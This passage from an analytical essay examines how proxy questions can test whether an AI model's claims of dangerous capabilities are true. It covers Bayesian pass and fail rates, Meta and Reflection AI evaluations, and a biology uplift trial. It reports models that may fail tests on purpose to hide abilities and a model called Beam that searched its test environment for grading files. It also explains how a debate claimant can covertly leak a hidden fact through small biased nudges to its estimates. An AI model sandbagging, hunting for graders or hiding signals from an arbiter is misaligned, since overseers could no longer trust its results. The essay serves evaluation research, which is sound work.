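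0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 69%

With three independent proxies, 0.9³ replaces 0.9 and 0.4³ replaces 0.4, which gives 92%. Proxies are independent if false claimants that pass one are no more likely than other false claimants to pass the next, and the same is true of truthful claimants. If all three proxies measure the same thing, a claimant that passes one passes them all, so the second and third add no evidence.

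| Result | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| No proxy yet | 50% |
| One pass | 69% |
| Three passes on independent proxies | 92% |
| Three passes on proxies that measure the same thing | 69% |
| One failure | 14% |

A failure changes the arbiter's opinion more than a pass does, because truthful claimants rarely fail. This holds only if a model fails because it doesn't know the answer, but a model can also fail by refusing. Meta noticed that one model, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described a general strategy for a hacking challenge without attempting it, which may partly explain its score of zero on the hardest challenges. Reflection AI counts a refusal as a wrong answer on three of its biology tests. Suppose a safety filter blocks a third of all passing answers, whether or not the claim is true. A pass still raises the chance that the claim is true to 69%, but a failure now lowers it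 only to 35%.

The number of attempts matters too. Meta counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. This makes sense for estimating risk, since a real attacker can keep trying, but it would be a very poor way to test a claim. With ten independent tries at the proxy in the example, a false claimant would pass at least once 99.4% of the time, so after a pass the arbiter would still be only about 50% confident that the claim is true.

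A proxy is most useful when false claimants almost never pass it. In the secret-file test described earlier, suppose the file contains a random six-digit number and the claimant reports it correctly. A guess would be right one time in a million, so a correct answer raises a 50% chance that the claimant has a way in to more than 99.99%. The arbiter must still be sure that the claimant couldn't have learned the number another way, such as from a careless tester. Whoever runs the test machine can record the attack, so the machine should belong to a trusted checker or run in a secure enclave.

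### Why an expert liar passes

In the example, false claimants pass 40% of the time on average, but they probably won't all have the same chance. Some will know the subject well and nearly always pass, while others will nearly always fail. Suppose that 40% of false claimants are experts who can answer any knowledge question, and that 90% of truthful claimants can too. A hundred correct answers then raise the chance that a claim is true to 69%, the same as a single correct answer would. If the arbiter already knows that the claimant is an expert, as it would with most leading AI models, it learns nothing new from the answers.

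Knowledge questions test competence more than honesty. A model can explain every common type of software flaw and still be lying about having found one in a particular browser. Practice tasks have the same weakness, since a model that breaks into ten training machines may never have broken into the program it names. Both are therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than that a particular result is correct.

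Meta's results suggest that similarly competent models can differ widely in honesty. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the biology part of WMDP, and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%. Meta also tested both models on MASK, which uses 1,000 scenarios to pressure a model to contradict what it has learned. Where testers could establish what the model had learned, gpt-oss-120b scored 87.3% for honesty and Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.8%. An arbiter who saw only the biology scores would have had no reason to trust one model more than the other.

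An honesty test wouldn't solve the problem of permitted refusals, though. Meta's scoring counts evasions and refusals as honest, so a model could do well by declining to answer. The scores also depend on the instructions a model receives, so a claimant that is honest under test conditions may be less honest under different instructions. When Meta told its own model to state what it knew and to reason openly about any conflict before answering, the model's score rose by 13.4 percentage points.

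As with hashmarks, a model may fail on purpose. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that models can do this in public tests to hide dangerous abilities. Reflection AI found no such deception in its DNA exercises, but Beam searched its test environment for files that might contain the grading rules or the expected answers, and found nothing that helped. A model that found the grading rules could use them to fail convincingly as well as to pass.

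### Checking a proxy against the real task

A real arbiter can't make up the pass rates, so somebody has to measure how well a proxy predicts what it stands for. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to do this for tests of uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They express uplift as a ratio, so a value of 2 means people with AI did twice as well.

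Their method has four steps:

1. Experts rate each task on 18 scales, such as its complexity, the chemistry it requires and how easily others would detect it.
2. A formula turns the ratings of a harmless task and a dangerous one into a similarity score, S.
3. Researchers measure uplift on both tasks in many such pairs and calculate how closely the results correlate.
4. They fit a curve that predicts from S whether a proxy will be valid.

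In their worked example, the proxy is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is to plan how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The similarity score is 0.78, and the curve gives

1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78)) = 1 / (1 + e^−1.99) ≈ 0.88

The 88% is calculated correctly, but it depends on two values, 0.75 and 1.59, that Vaccaro and colleagues assumed for illustration. No experiment has fitted them. These values also produce a curve so flat that it hardly distinguishes a good substitute from an irrelevant one. A proxy with a similarity of 0 would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% chance.

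The score of 0.78 depends on how much weight each scale gets, and Vaccaro and colleagues don't list the weights they used. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, gives 0.90 for the same ratings if every scale counts equally. A single score also hides that the two tasks have similar ratings for knowledge and resources but very different ones for risk. Detectability, for example, is 0.9 for the proxy and 0.3 for the target.

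They also set a low standard for validity. A proxy counts as valid if its results correlate at 0.25 or higher with results on the target, so it may account for only about 6% of the variation. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that a proxy should account for more than 25%, a threshold that corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

The third step is circular because it needs results on the dangerous task, and researchers who could obtain those safely would have little need for a proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues would start with tasks similar to the proxy and only later extend the findings to less similar ones. This assumes dangerous tasks follow the same pattern as harmless ones, but their paper also argues that findings about ordinary work with AI don't readily carry over to malicious tasks, where people hide their methods and exploit weaknesses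 in systems.

Trusted checkers could run the comparison in private, at least for software. Researchers could also use secrets that have since become public. Suppose someone had put proxy questions to a model about each flaw in Anthropic's ledger before the company disclosed the details. Once the details were public, researchers could count how often the model had passed the questions about genuine flaws and how often it had passed those about false alarms. The arbiter's calculation uses those two rates, although they might not hold for a newer model or another kind of program. For pathogens, a comparable set of disclosed secrets may never exist.

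### From written answers to laboratory work

Researchers can at least test whether good written answers go with success in practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, so the trial was itself a practice task.

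All the participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants in both groups received no protocol and had to choose their own materials. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

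Written tests from the same period would have suggested a larger effect. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Vaccaro and colleagues list a trial in which people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high on a written planning task as people without it. The equivalent ratio for completing the core sequence in the laboratory was 0.79. The two tasks were too different to compare directly, but the gap is a reason not to treat a written score as a measure of practical help.

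The models may still have helped in the laboratory trial. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would be a reduction, to 2.62 times. A fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be designed to detect, looks unlikely here.

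This is partly because the models were better at some kinds of help than others. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more. It also measured how much the models helped people, not whether the models' claims were true. A model could truthfully say that it knows how to do something even if a novice couldn't do it with the model's help. The trial is therefore evidence that written tests can overstate practical danger, but it is little help in judging whether a model that passes a proxy is honest.

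Reflection AI's results for Beam show a similar gap without a laboratory:

| Test | Beam's score | Rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th |
| Questions on advanced biology | 37.9% | 8th |
| Questions on virology | 52% | Joint 3rd |
| Questions on human pathogens | 61% | 1st |
| DNA design task, marked by a program | 82.1% | 11th |
| DNA design task, marked by three other models | 27.9% | 11th |

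Beam scored highest on questions about dangerous pathogens and near the bottom on the two tasks that required it to use software tools over many steps. Each task used only ten DNA sequences, and the top five models on the pathogen questions were within one percentage point of each other, so the exact ranks aren't reliable. Beam also solved every sequence in the task marked by a program at least once in three attempts, so it was more inconsistent than incapable.

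Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another downloadable model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 total. The company acknowledged that the result wasn't statistically significant, yet concluded that neither model materially helps novices. Ten people per model are too few for that conclusion, because if a model enabled one novice in ten to succeed, a group of ten would contain no successes about 35% of the time.

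Both developers rely mainly on comparisons with models that are already available. Meta judged that its model added no new risk because it generally scored at or below the level of similar models, and Reflection AI reasoned in much the same way. For such comparisons, a proxy only has to rank the models correctly, not measure danger. But the standard changes with every release. Beam scored 52% on virology questions, which was typical of its rivals but above the 21.1% that human experts had scored.

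### What harmless answers reveal together

A proxy question may be safe to answer by itself and still contribute to a leak. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows how this can happen in a form of debate where the claimant states the probability of each next bit of a computation. Because the claimant can only estimate these probabilities, the rules have to tolerate small errors. A claimant can therefore pass on a hidden fact by raising every estimate slightly if the fact is true and lowering every estimate slightly if it is false. No single estimate is wrong enough to lose a challenge, but someone who reads the whole record can detect the pattern.

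The paper proves that if each nudge has size Δ and the debate lasts T rounds, the disclosure grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T until the reader has learned the hidden fact. If the nudges are small enough, the claimant wins about as often as it would without them. The paper gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One side can win with accurate evidence that it also chose to suggest that poor maintenance was to blame.

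Information theorists measure disclosure in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. At 0.05 bits a round, an answer reveals almost nothing, but 100 such rounds could reveal 5 bits, enough to pick one of 32 equally likely options. These figures are illustrative and assume that every round reveals new information. In the paper, the hidden fact has only two possible values, so the total can't exceed one bit. The paper also isn't about hazardous content, so applying its result to proxy questions is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because a series of proxy answers can also reveal too much even when each answer follows the rules.

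An honest claimant can leak information without meaning to. In another of the paper's examples, a long list contains some marked entries, three quarters of them in one half of the list. A program picks entries at random until it finds a marked one, then reports its position. Every report is correct, but each has a 75% chance of coming from the half with more marked entries. If three independent searches all end in the same half, a reader who initially thought both halves equally likely can be 96% sure which half has more. In the same way, a claimant that keeps giving examples of minor bugs from one part of a codebase may reveal where it found the serious one.

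Refusals can leak information too. If a claimant answers questions about nine parts of a program and refuses to discuss the tenth, it has shown attackers where to look. It would be safer to fix in advance which topics the claimant will refuse to discuss, whether or not they contain the secret, though the arbiter would then miss some harmless answers.

### Choosing and limiting the questions

The most obvious precaution is to limit the number of questions. If a secret is one of about a million possibilities, a leak of 5 bits still leaves more than 30,000. But an attacker who has already narrowed the search to 32 would learn the whole secret from the same 5 bits. A safe limit therefore depends on what attackers already know, which the designer can only guess. The limit also has to cover all conversations about the secret together, because several questioners could combine the answers they receive.

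Limiting the number of questions need not weaken the evidence much if the proxies are good. In the earlier example, three independent passes raise the chance that a claim is true to 92%, and five raise it to 98%. Further questions add little certainty but can still leak information.

The choice of questions matters more than their number. In the map game, the questioner learned nothing about the colouring because it could have made up a list of similar answers without the claimant. A proxy question is similarly safe if the questioner can predict a truthful claimant's answer, because the answer then reveals only whether the claimant passed. WMDP questions meet this condition because the questioner has the answer key, but an expert making a false claim can answer them too. A question about which part of a program contains the flaw might expose a liar, but an honest answer would help attackers.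 The random number in the secret file avoids both problems, since the questioner already knows it and a false claimant has almost no chance of guessing it.

Neither the claimant nor the questioner should choose the questions freely, because a claimant would choose ones it could pass and a dishonest questioner would choose those that revealed the most. A third party could write a list of questions, publish a hash of it before the exchange begins, and draw from it at random. The third party should also publish every result, because a false claimant that passes 40% of proxy questions would pass about eight out of twenty and could otherwise advertise only the best three. For studies of uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that national AI institutes keep access-controlled records of each study's plan from before data collection starts, which would make it harder to report only the convenient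 results.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* suggests shorter exchanges, less precise answers and restricted access to the record, but warns that each could also make the verdict less accurate and would therefore need its own analysis. The one defence it works out in detail lets the questioner challenge the average error over many rounds as well as the error in a single round, which exposes a claimant whose errors always lean the same way. Checking four times as many rounds can reveal a lean half as large, but gives the arbiter more work. This defence limits deliberate signalling, but not patterns that happen to arise in an honest claimant's correct answers.

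These precautions work best for software, where a tester can plant a number for the claimant to find. Nobody has a safe equivalent for a claim that a change would make a pathogen spread more easily. The questioner can test the claimant's knowledge of virology and watch it plan harmless experiments, but an expert claimant would pass both tests even if it had made up its discovery.
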